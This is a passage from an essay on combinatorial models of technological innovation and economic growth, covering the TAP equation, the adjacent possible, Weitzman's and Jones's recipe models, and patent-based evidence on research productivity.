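Moving CADO-NFS to a GPU was worth the effort, but researchers may drop an idea that runs badly on the machines they have. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

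Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers knew by the late 1980s how to train networks with several layers, but the processors of the time were poorly suited to the work. Hooker thinks this helped other approaches to AI stay ahead for decades. She worries that the same thing is now happening to alternatives to neural networks, since chips built for matrix multiplication make other ideas look slow and expensive. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described such a case in 2019. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images, needed operations that ran poorly on chips and software tuned for ordinary networks.

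It is hard to tell how many good ideas have failed because the right hardware wasn't available. We know that neural networks were worth running on better hardware because they eventually got it. An idea that never got suitable hardware may have been unlucky, or it may have been bad. Slow training is a real drawback rather than bad luck if no affordable chip could fix it.

The word "lottery" also suggests that the hardware is fixed before the ideas compete, but companies designed the TPU and tensor cores after neural networks had started to do well. Chance probably matters most at the beginning. Later, each success brings more money for chips that suit the winning approach, which is the kind of lock-in Arthur describes.

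### Whether anyone could list the uses in advance

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that no one can list everything an object could be used for. By his argument, even a very careful engineer in 1999 could not have written down everything a graphics chip could ever do. His usual example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. An object's uses depend on its surroundings and on what people want, as well as on the object itself. Kauffman concludes that because there is no definite list of surroundings and wants, there is no definite list of uses, and no procedure could generate one.

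If he is right, forecasters cannot give the odds of each possible use, because they have no list of the uses. Even giving the odds of a die roll requires knowing that the die has six faces. Any use that people do find may also become the basis of further technologies that nobody had listed. Arthur and Polak's simulation did not have this problem, because they wrote the list of needs themselves.

One reply to Kauffman's claim is that a list of uses is easy to produce if it can be any length. A computer could print every possible English sentence of up to 50 words, and one of them would be "use the graphics chip to train a neural network". This makes his claim less absolute, but most of the practical difficulty remains, because printing the sentences does not identify which ones describe something that works and that people will want.

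People can also foresee many uses without a complete list. Anyone who knew that graphics chips multiplied matrices quickly could look up which other calculations depend on matrices, and by 2004 Oh and Jung had already tried running a neural network on one. Some forecasts do not require naming the uses. Based on the drug study, it is reasonable to expect that a new batch of 83 drugs would acquire many unrelated uses over the next 15 years, and that a few of the drugs would account for most of those uses. It would be much harder to predict which drug would acquire many new uses, as thalidomide did.

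## The adjacent possible and equations that predict explosive growth

Kauffman doubts that anyone can list all the uses of an object in advance, but he has helped write equations for how many new things people will make. The equations start from what he calls the adjacent possible, which is everything people could make in one step from what exists now. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014) describe how the adjacent possible keeps expanding, because each new thing puts others within reach. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* illustrates this with a baby learning to talk. Her first word will almost certainly come from a short list that includes "mama" and "papa", but not "serendipity". Once she can say simple words, she can try harder ones.

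The size of the adjacent possible depends on what counts as a step. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman write in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) that the adjacent possible already included the Space Shuttle when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century. Under the one-step definition it did not, because the Shuttle also needed digital computers, which nobody had built yet. Steps were clearly defined in Arthur and Polak's simulation, but there is no agreed definition of a step for real technology.

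### The TAP equation term by term

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation that takes its name from the theory of the adjacent possible:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i), with i running from 2 to M(t).

Here M(t) is the number of different items at step t. A share μ of them drops out of use at each step, so the first term is the number that remain. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yield something new. The sum adds the new items made from pairs, triples and so on, up to the combination of all M items.

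Suppose there are 10 items and a tenth of them disappear at each step. They form 45 pairs and 120 triples. If one pair in 100 and one triple in 1,000 succeed, and larger combinations never do, the next step has 9 + 0.45 + 0.12 = 9.57 items, so this stock shrinks. (The fractions make sense as averages.)

In the most extreme case, no items are lost and every combination succeeds. Two items form one pair, for a total of three items. Those three form three pairs and a triple, for a total of seven. Those seven form 120 combinations, for a total of 127, and the next step gives 2¹²⁷ − 1, or about 10³⁸. The step after that gives far more items than there are particles in the observable universe.

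Some of this growth comes from counting the same combinations again at every step. Cortês and colleagues correct for this and get the sequence 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, which grows almost as explosively.

### Why the stock barely grows and then explodes

With n items, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. When another item arrives, all the old combinations remain available. Inventors can also add the new item to each of them, or pair it with each of the n old items. The total becomes

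2(2ⁿ − n − 1) + n,

which is more than double. Ten items form 1,013 combinations, for example, and eleven form 2,036.

If a fixed share of combinations succeeds, the wait for the next item at least halves each time one arrives. If the first wait is 100 years, the next ones are at most 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and so on. Even infinitely many of these waits add up to no more than 200 years. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called a finite-time blow-up. The TAP equation itself adds a finite number of items at each step, so the stock never becomes infinite. Cortês and colleagues count it as having blown up once it passes 10 billion. The table gives some of their results when all combinations have the same success rate.

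| Items at the start | Success rate | Loss rate per step | Steps until blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.004999 | 686 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | never |

A lower success rate α delays the blow-up without preventing it. Losses can prevent it, but only if they outpace additions from the start. If M₀ is the number of items at the start, the critical loss rate is

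α(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1) / M₀.

With two items and a success rate of 0.01, the critical loss rate is 0.005. The stock dies out above that rate and explodes below it, with almost nothing in between. Even a loss rate a fiftieth of a percent below the critical rate only delays the explosion from step 85 to step 686. With ten items and the same success rate, the critical rate is about 1.01, so no loss rate could stop the growth, because people cannot lose more than 100% of their items.

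Combining many items is presumably harder than combining a few. Cortês and colleagues allow for this by dividing the success rate by a fixed number for each additional item in a combination. Starting from two items, the blow-up took 18 steps when they divided by 10, 144 when they divided by 100, and 1,392 when they divided by 1,000. A larger divisor lengthens the flat stretch before the blow-up roughly in proportion, but doesn't prevent the blow-up.

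People also improve single items without combining them. In another variant, these improvements add 1 percent to the stock at each step, while only one combination in a million succeeds. The stock grows by a steady 1 percent per step for about 200 steps, then explodes with almost no warning.

In that example the explosion begins with only about 17 items, which suggests that the equation gives far too much weight to large combinations. A hundred items form about 10³⁰ combinations, most of which contain roughly 50 items. Jet engines have thousands of parts, but nobody invents one by combining thousands of parts at random. If only pairs counted, a 101st item would raise the number of combinations from 4,950 to 5,050, or by 2 percent. The stock could still grow explosively, because additions would increase with the square of its size, but the argument from doubling would no longer apply.

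### When chance decides between explosion and extinction

Steel and colleagues studied a version that depends on chance. At any moment, every group of items has a small probability of producing a new item, and every item has a small probability of disappearing. They proved that the stock of items always either dies out or explodes, and that the average time until either happens is finite.

Without losses, it always explodes. If λₙ is the rate at which new items appear when there are n of them, the average wait for the next one is 1/λₙ. The average time to the explosion is the sum of all these waits, from the starting number of items to infinity. In their main example, the success rate falls by a factor of 100 with each additional item in a combination, which gives

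λₙ = 1.01ⁿ − 1.

When the process starts with 10 items, the average time to the explosion is 241.73 units, with a standard deviation of 12.26. The first new item takes almost 10 units to appear on average. Getting from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units, and getting from 100 to infinity takes only about 47 more.

Steel and colleagues also simulated this example with a loss rate of 0.01. Of ten runs, seven exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterward, but until then they could still die out. The simulations limited each combination to at most four items. This cap made little difference, since without losses the stock still took only about 250 steps on average to reach 5,000 items.

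### An equation for the Industrial Revolution

World output per person has followed a similar curve. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) put it at between 450 and 700 dollars a year before the Industrial Revolution, about 870 in 1870 and over 7,600 in 2008, all in 1990 prices. They argue that the takeoff needed no special cause, because people had been tinkering with goods and combining them for at least 200,000 years and the number of combinations eventually exploded.

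Their model allows combinations of up to four goods and does not count losses separately. They measure technology by M, the number of different goods, and calculate world output as

Y = M · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3),

where K is capital and L is population. People reinvest a quarter of output, and in the main version 6 percent of capital wears out in each period. Starting with 50 or 88 goods in AD 1, the simulated output follows estimates of actual world output up to 2015 reasonably well.

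Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable, and that its start in England was largely an accident. Other scholars have credited causes such as Calvinism or the institutions that followed England's revolution of 1688, but the model produces a takeoff without either. Koppl and colleagues accept that governments and thieves can discourage invention, and they retell a Roman story in which the emperor has an artisan killed for making unbreakable glass, which might have made gold worthless. But in the model, such behavior only lowers P, the general probability that a combination succeeds, and even a very low P eventually leads to a takeoff.

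This conclusion depends on P not falling too fast as goods accumulate. With combinations of up to four goods, additions grow roughly with the fourth power of the stock. If P were inversely proportional to the cube of the stock, growth would be only exponential. Koppl and colleagues say that letting P vary would complicate the story without changing its main outline, but that is true only for some kinds of variation. Losses can also prevent growth from taking off, as in three of the ten runs by Steel and colleagues, although this becomes less likely as the stock grows.

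P also determines when the takeoff happens. Halving P doubles the wait, so a takeoff around 1800 in a model starting in AD 1 would instead come around 3600. The laws and beliefs that the model leaves out could therefore still explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did, which is much of what historians want to know.

The fit to world output is weak evidence for the model. Four of its nine adjustable values describe invention: the number of goods in AD 1, P, and two that set how quickly the chance of success falls as combinations get larger. None of the four comes from historical records. As a literal count, 50 or 88 goods is far too low for AD 1, since Steel and colleagues think people in Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier. In practice, M is a productivity index that the researchers tuned to match output. The time scale is also unclear,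 because with the success rates they list, the number of goods would explode from 50 in about 60 steps. Either each step stands for about three decades or the rates behind the fit were lower.

Koppl and colleagues also took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it from the model. World population stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply, so it accounts for part of the bend in the output curve.

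Other models produce much the same curve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits world population with a rule that growth is proportional to the square of population, and world output with a rule that growth is proportional to output raised to the power 1.5. Neither rule involves the number of goods. Steel and colleagues mention that outside changes such as mass production and international transport may have raised the rate of invention over a century or two, but reply that those changes also arose from combinations of earlier ideas and products. That may be true, but nobody can establish it from the shape of the curve.

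*Explaining Technology* (2023), a later book by Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, adds data on American patents filed between 1835 and 2010, including the citations between them. Citations are better evidence than output because they record links between particular inventions. The book still describes the explosion as inevitable once the process had begun.

### A population explosion due on November 13, 2026

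In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated in *Science* that if world population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date we have just reached. Bacteria with unlimited food grow exponentially, but as Hart (2026) explains in *News just in*, the paper's point was that human populations can grow even faster because people are ingenious.

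A simplified version of the equation, with population N in millions and t as the year, is

N = 215,000 / (2026 − t).

On this curve, population doubles each time the time left until the predicted infinity halves, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The formula gives 3.3 billion people for 1960, 6.5 billion for 1993 and 13.4 billion for 2010. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) gives the actual population in autumn 2026 as about 8.3 billion.

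The missed date does not alone disprove the equation. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the calculation had an error of five and a half years either way, and that von Foerster chose November 13 because it was his birthday. The slowdown in population growth is much stronger evidence against the equation. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. But the growth rate had been falling since about 1970, and Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

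Von Foerster may not have expected the explosion at all. Koppl and colleagues think he was sincere about a date around 2026, though joking about the exact day. Rocha (2026), who discussed von Foerster’s paper with him, disagrees in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*. Rocha says von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to slow growth, and wanted people to act before the limits of a finite planet slowed it.

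Estimates of such dates also change with the data used. Bellina and colleagues note that Charlemagne, with population data up to the year 800, would have predicted an explosion 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one 30 years ahead. Von Foerster and his co-authors also traced the curve back to a single person, whom they called Adam, and dated him to almost 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

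Bellina and colleagues stress that these infinities come from treating time as continuous, and that models with separate time steps never reach them. But a stepwise equation that reaches 10³⁸ items is no more believable than one that reaches infinity. A more serious problem for forecasts of technology is that P, like the birth rate, depends on what people do.

### Models in which novelty slows down

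The adjacent possible can keep expanding without explosive growth. Tria and colleagues model it as an urn of colored balls. At each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same color, so familiar colors become more common. If the color has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls of entirely new colors, which represent the possibilities that the novelty opens up.

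When ρ is larger than ν, the number of different colors drawn grows roughly as the number of draws raised to the power ν/ρ. If that power is one half, finding ten times as many colors takes a hundred times as many draws. The urn never runs out of new colors, but they come up less and less often. The crucial difference from the TAP equation is that each novelty in the urn adds a fixed number of possibilities instead of at least doubling them.

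Tria and colleagues found the same slowdown in four kinds of records: the words in texts, the songs people played online, the Wikipedia pages they edited, and the tags they attached to photographs and other items. Novelties also tended to cluster. Someone who discovers a song, for example, may look for others by the same artist. When the researchers shuffled the order of events, much of this clustering disappeared, which supports the idea that one novelty leads to another.

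Many of these novelties were new only to the person who encountered them, such as an old song heard for the first time, so the records are weak evidence of how quickly people invent things. The slowdown is also measured per event rather than per year. If people did ten times as much each year, they could find more novelties annually even though novelties made up a smaller share of what they did.

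Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, avoid the explosion in another way, by counting how many products on a fixed list can be made from a given set of components. Their recipe collection contains 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. A cook with a third of the ingredients can make an average of 597 recipes, or about 1 percent, because a recipe is possible only if every ingredient is available. Having a third of the ingredients leaves about a third of the one-ingredient recipes, a ninth of the two-ingredient ones, and so on. The number of possible recipes therefore rises steeply as the cook gets more ingredients, but it can never exceed the number in the collection.

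The value of a component also changes as the set grows. Cayenne appears in 7,950 of the recipes and cocoa in only 4,801, but cayenne recipes have more ingredients on average. In the smaller kitchen, about 1.8 percent of the cocoa recipes remain possible and 0.5 percent of the cayenne ones, so cocoa is more useful there. Fink and colleagues compared choosing components by their usefulness now with choosing them by their usefulness later. For software tools, the first approach initially allowed about ten times as many products, but the second eventually allowed many more. The TAP equation cannot represent such choices because it treats all items alike.

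In the kitchen, a finished dish does not become an ingredient, but Arthur's account depends on finished technologies becoming components. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) add this step and find that it can raise or lower the chance of making something new. They tested their formula on historical data from three fields and concluded that people had built new technologies by combining existing ones, not from scratch.

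American patents show that growth depends heavily on whether new items can themselves be combined. Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of the patent office's technology codes, whose number grew roughly linearly until 1980. In their model, each additional code multiplies the number of new combinations by about the same factor, so patents grow exponentially, as they did for most of the twentieth century. The growth is not explosive because a new patent does not automatically create a new code. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) finds that only a small subset of the possible combinations became inventions, so inventors were not short of combinations either.

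### Obsolescence and limited resources

In the basic TAP equation, an item that survives stays as useful for new combinations as it ever was. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, let inventions age, so that inventors become less likely to build on them. If the chance of reuse falls slowly, as a power γ of an invention's age, a blow-up is still possible. It happens when the number of earlier inventions in each combination is greater than

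1 / (1 − γ).

With γ at one half, for example, combinations of three explode and combinations of two do not.

If the chance of reusing an invention falls exponentially with its age, growth never becomes explosive. Inventors then draw almost entirely on a fixed number of recent inventions, however many older ones exist, so the number of usable combinations levels off and the total number of inventions grows linearly. The early part of the curve still looks explosive, so a forecaster could fit it well and wrongly predict an explosion.

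This result depends on how Solé and colleagues measure age. In their model an invention gets older each time another one appears, not as the years pass. If inventions instead became obsolete after, say, 50 years, the number still usable would grow as invention sped up, and a blow-up would again be possible. Exponential aging also seems too severe for some components. Engineers still use screws and gears, which were invented long before most of the machines that contain them.

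*Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) puts a ceiling on the number of items and assumes that invention uses up resources that grow back. If the resources recover quickly, the number of items stays low at first, then rises steeply and levels off. If they recover more slowly, the number rises and falls in cycles, because each burst of invention exhausts the resources needed for the next. If they recover more slowly still, invention collapses after a brief rise. Because the ceiling is an assumption, the model can't be used to estimate where a real one might be.

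Cortês and colleagues propose a more specific limit, the number of inventors available to devise and test combinations. They left the equation for later work, but economists had been studying a similar limit since the 1990s.

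## Why growth has stayed moderate in economic models of recombination

*Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) reports that American income per person rose from about $1,800 in 1850 to about $33,000 by 2004, or just under 2 percent a year. The number of possible combinations grows much faster. Twenty objects, such as the steps in assembling a computer chip, have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. Someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would still have more than four-fifths of them left.

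Martin Weitzman argued that growth stays moderate because people lack the resources to develop most of the combinations open to them. Jones later argued instead that better combinations become rare so quickly that even an explosive increase in the number of possible combinations produces only steady growth.

### Weitzman's model of costly research

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared invention to an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates plants to get new varieties. In the simplest version of his model, researchers pair existing ideas. Each new pair may or may not lead to something useful, and finding out takes resources. His example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for a light bulb filament before one worked. A successful idea joins the stock of ideas available for pairing, so inventors could later use the bulb in headlights and desk lamps.

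A stock of A ideas forms A(A − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers have already tried the older pairs, so the number of new seeds, H, is the current number of pairs minus the number one period earlier. The model therefore counts each pair only once, unlike the basic TAP equation.

Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas. One in a hundred pairs of ideas succeeds, and testing each pair costs $1 million. The table shows the arithmetic, with the number of successes rounded down.

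| Period | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Successes if researchers test them all | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | $153 trillion |

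The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. Spending all of it on research would pay for every test in any one period through the fifth, but for only about one in seven of the tests in period 6. From then on, the number of inventions depends on the processing limit, which is how many pairs people can afford to test.

Weitzman's own version is less abrupt, because researchers can spread their money over more pairs and accept a lower chance of success on each. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, writes the number of new ideas as

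ΔA = H · π(J/H),

where J is total spending on research and π is the chance that a seed succeeds. This chance is zero without spending, and it rises with spending per seed, but by less and less. When seeds are extremely plentiful, J/H is close to zero, and π(J/H) is close to π′(0) · J/H, where π′(0) is the slope of π at zero. H then cancels out, leaving

ΔA ≈ π′(0) · J.

Suppose that π(x) = 0.01 · x/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars per seed, and that researchers have $1 billion. With a thousand seeds, they get 5 new ideas on average. With a million they get almost 10, and with a billion they still get almost 10. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) describes the same effect in terms of cost. The average cost of a new idea falls as seeds become more plentiful, but never below 1/π′(0), which is $100 million in this example.

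Growth then settles at a steady percentage. A country with twice as many ideas and twice as much capital produces twice as much. If it spends a fixed share of its output on research, it also gets twice as many new ideas each year, so its percentage growth stays the same.

Weitzman assumed the fixed share. Tsur and Zemel worked out how much a society should spend if it prefers consumption now to consumption later, and found that a fixed share is the best choice in the long run, provided that the economy keeps growing. This requires enough starting capital and a long-run return on investment higher than the rate at which people discount the future. Otherwise growth eventually stops, however many combinations remain untried. Koppl and colleagues, who called the Industrial Revolution inevitable, did not include the cost of inventors' experiments in their model.

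Steady growth in Weitzman's model also depends on new pairs being as promising as old ones were for the same spending. Clancy points out that this need not be true. Ideas that are themselves complicated combinations may be harder to combine, in which case growth can stop. If combining gets easier instead, growth can become explosive. Weitzman considered both possibilities, but his model alone does not determine which applies.

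### The best of many recipes

Counting ideas also ignores their quality. The light bulb was valuable almost entirely because it was better than the candle, rather than because it gave people a second source of light. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) therefore tracks the quality of the best idea. Jones recounts that when the economist Paul Romer presented his calculations of the number of possible combinations at a seminar, fellow economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream", meaning possible to make but not worth having.

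In Jones's model, each recipe has a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe they have found. Let K be the number of recipes they have evaluated, Z the productivity of the best one, and F̄(x) the chance that a random recipe reaches at least x. All K recipes fall below x with probability (1 − F̄(x))ᴷ. If x is the level that a random recipe reaches with probability m/K, this becomes

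Pr[K · F̄(Z) ≥ m] = (1 − m/K)ᴷ,

which approaches e⁻ᵐ as K grows. So K · F̄(Z) settles into a random quantity with an average of 1, whatever the distribution of recipes, as long as it is continuous. Put more simply, the chance that the next recipe beats the best one so far is about 1/K. Temperature records work the same way. If the climate is stable, the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K. To estimate the best recipe, one can therefore solve F̄(Z) = 1/K.

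Samuel Kortum had used a similar model in 1997 without any combinations. He needed a Pareto distribution, in which F̄(x) = x^(−β), so that

Z ≈ K^(1/β).

Very good recipes are fairly common in this distribution. If β = 2 and the number of recipes grows by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by about 2 percent a year.

Jones wanted to get steady growth from distributions in which very good recipes are much rarer. In the exponential distribution, F̄(x) = e^(−θx), which gives

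Z ≈ (ln K)/θ.

If the number of recipes grew by 4 percent a year, productivity would rise by the same absolute amount every year, and its percentage growth would fade toward zero. But N ingredients make 2ᴺ recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out. Setting K = 2ᴺ gives

Z ≈ N · (ln 2)/θ.

Productivity now grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients. Doubling the ingredients from 100 to 200 squares the number of possible recipes, from about 10³⁰ to about 10⁶⁰. With θ = 1, the productivity of the best recipe only doubles, from about 69 to about 139.

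Other distributions give very different results. The table uses the rule F̄(Z) = 1/K, with β = 2 for the Pareto distribution and standard versions of the rest.

| Distribution of recipes | Improvement in the best recipe from N = 100 to N = 200 | Productivity growth if N grows at a steady percentage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | about 10¹⁵ times | explosive |
| Lognormal | about 140 times | keeps accelerating |
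| Exponential | 2 times | same rate as N |
| Normal | 1.4 times | half the rate of N |
| Gompertz | 1.2 times | fades toward zero |

Jones no longer needs Kortum's assumption, but he still has to assume that very good recipes are neither too common nor too rare, and nobody has measured how common they are. Clancy defends the normal distribution by arguing that a technology's quality may be something like an average of many separate influences. This is reasonable if the influences add together, but if they multiply, as when one bad part ruins a machine, the same reasoning leads to the lognormal distribution and accelerating growth.

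### Whether anyone can sort through so many recipes

With 266 ingredients, there are about as many possible recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Jones assumes researchers learn how productive every recipe is. He suggests they can dismiss combinations as unpromising as chicken ice cream almost instantly, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind.

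Weitzman's model has no such free sorting. If every recipe cost something to evaluate, K could grow only as fast as research budgets, and growth would slow. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the slowdown by drawing each recipe's productivity from a standard normal distribution. When the best recipe so far has a productivity of 0, half of new recipes beat it. At 1, about one in six do, and at 5, fewer than one in 3 million do.

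The theorem also assumes that each recipe's productivity is independent of all the others. If that were true, researchers could not sort good recipes from bad without trying each one. But people can reject chicken ice cream without tasting it because they know what similar dishes are like. Jones says that his result probably survives some correlation between recipes, but he leaves the question for later work.

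What limits growth in his model is the number of ingredients that researchers can take on. With R researchers, the number of ingredients added per year is

αRᵠ¹Nᵠ²,

where α, φ₁ and φ₂ are constants. A value of φ₁ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A positive φ₂ means that earlier discoveries make later ones easier. A negative value means that researchers have already taken the easy discoveries, like anglers at a pond with few fish left. In the simplest case, with φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0, ingredients eventually grow at the same percentage rate as researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing, percentage growth would fade away, whereas in Tsur and Zemel's model it can continue forever with a constant workforce.

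### Evidence from patents and publications

The Pareto and exponential distributions give different predictions for how often improvements occur. In Kortum's model, a new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average, so a constant flow of improvements is enough for steady growth. Patent counts seemed to fit this, because American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985.

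With an exponential distribution, each new record exceeds the last by 1/θ on average, so the percentage gain shrinks as the record rises. Steady percentage growth therefore requires more and more records each year. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and produces about 0.7 records on average.

The United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them to American inventors. By Kortum's reasoning, the rise in patents should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, but it did not. Legal changes have made patents harder to compare across periods than within one, so Jones also looks at patents from before the largest changes. Between 1950 and 1990, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes, by an average of 3.6 percent a year. Academic publications have grown by between 3.3 and 4.4 percent a year since 1970, depending on the database.

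Jones also uses a count of breakthrough patents, which other researchers identified by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. The annual number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but unevenly. It fell sharply during the Second World War, was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Income per person did not follow these swings.

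The figures are evidence against a constant flow of improvements, as long as patents and papers are a fair measure of valuable ideas. They are weaker evidence for recombination, because any model in which each improvement is a smaller percentage gain than the last would predict rising numbers, whether or not inventors combine existing ideas.

Jones's model also wrongly predicts that the reward for inventing the best recipe nearly disappears. As the percentage gap between the best recipe and the runner-up shrinks, a firm with the best recipe can charge only slightly more than its rivals. In reality, firms keep earning substantial markups and continue to differ in productivity. Jones accepts that explaining this would take a richer theory.

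### Falling research productivity

Economic growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, which economists call research productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured both for various industries, products and firms. They found that the number of researchers had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Maintaining that pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

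Jones's model predicts this. In its simplest version, each researcher adds the same number of ingredients every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed would mean the stock had also grown 18-fold. The finding is harder to reconcile with Tsur and Zemel's model, in which a constant workforce can produce steady growth.

Measuring progress against a constant percentage suits the question of why growth is moderate, because incomes have to rise by a constant percentage for growth to stay at 2 percent. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions using this standard to judge whether ideas are harder to find. The objection has some force, because going from a billion transistors to two billion adds a million times as many as going from one thousand to two thousand. Engineers who needed 18 times the effort for that have not obviously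 become less productive.

Newer research disputes the finding itself. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues, who followed American firms' research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades. They found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas for each dollar of research. This could still fit Jones's model, in which researchers can produce as many patents as before while each raises productivity by a smaller percentage. But Fort and her colleagues also found that it has not become harder for firms to turn their ideas into growth, which fits the model less easily. A firm can grow at its competitors' expense, however, so growth in individual firms may not match growth in the whole economy.

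### The burden of knowledge

Research might get harder partly because researchers have more to learn first. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The burden of knowledge and the ‘death of the Renaissance man’*, argues that each generation of inventors can respond by studying longer or by specializing more narrowly. Longer study leaves less time for inventing. Someone who starts at 30 instead of 25 and works until 65 loses an eighth of their career. Specialization saves time, but it makes inventors depend more on teams.

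His data on inventors fit this account. In the summary in Organizations and Markets' *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009), he reports that age at first invention, specialization and teamwork all increased over time. He thinks the burden helps explain why productivity growth did not speed up in the twentieth century despite an enormous expansion in research. The trends could also have other causes, such as universities requiring longer degrees or companies organizing research in larger groups.

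Specialization makes recombination harder because many combinations involve components that no one person knows. Suppose ten people each know a different ten of 100 components. Each person can think of 45 pairs alone, for a total of 450. The other 4,500 pairs require two people to talk to each other. Good interfaces reduce this problem, but they help less when someone wants to change a module or use it in a way its designers did not expect.

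### What would happen if research became cheap

If a test in Clancy's example cost $1,000 instead of $1 million, testing all the pairs in period 6 would cost only $153 billion. But the next period would add about 1.2 trillion pairs, which would cost about $1,200 trillion to test. Making tests a thousand times cheaper therefore delays the processing limit by only one period.

Cheaper tests would still raise the rate of growth after that. In an example of Tsur and Zemel's, the long-run return on investment, r, is proportional to π′(0)^(1−a), where a is capital's weight in production, and growth is

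(r − ρ)/σ.

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. With a = 1/3, r = 5 percent, ρ = 2 percent and σ = 1.5, growth is 2 percent a year. If research became twice as effective per dollar, r would permanently rise to about 7.9 percent and growth to almost 4 percent. Growth could become explosive again only if the cost of a new idea kept falling toward zero.

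In the simplest version of Jones's model, if the number of researchers was growing by 2 percent a year, doubling it once would also raise growth from 2 to 4 percent. But growth would then slow, falling to about 2.5 percent after fifty years. Productivity would eventually be twice as high as it would otherwise have been. To keep growth at 4 percent, the number of researchers would have to grow by 4 percent every year.

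If every evaluation in Jones's model required resources, easier testing would help much less. Starting from 10³⁰ recipes with an exponential distribution, testing a thousand times as many would improve the best one by only 10 percent. With the Pareto distribution and β = 2, the best one would be about 32 times as good. The value of easier testing therefore depends on how rare excellent combinations are. It also depends on whether people, or the AI systems that Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors add to such a model, can recognize good combinations without testing them.

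People could also start to manufacture research labor. The number of researchers could then rise with output, even if the population stayed the same. In the simplest version of Jones's model, this would produce steady exponential growth. If earlier discoveries also made later ones easier, growth would be explosive.

Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives an example based on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. He assumes that each step of 0.1 up the scale takes twice as much inventive effort as the last. If each step also lets people build ten times as many robot inventors, progress speeds up fivefold with each step, so successive steps take 100 years, 20 years, 4 years and then less than one. With four times as many robots per step, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. With fewer than twice as many, each step takes longer than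 the one before.

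## How often inventions are new combinations, and which ones succeed

To measure how often inventions are new combinations, researchers need records that list each invention's parts. They have used American patents, which examiners sort by technology, and medicines, which chemists can divide into standard groups of atoms.

### Two centuries of American patents

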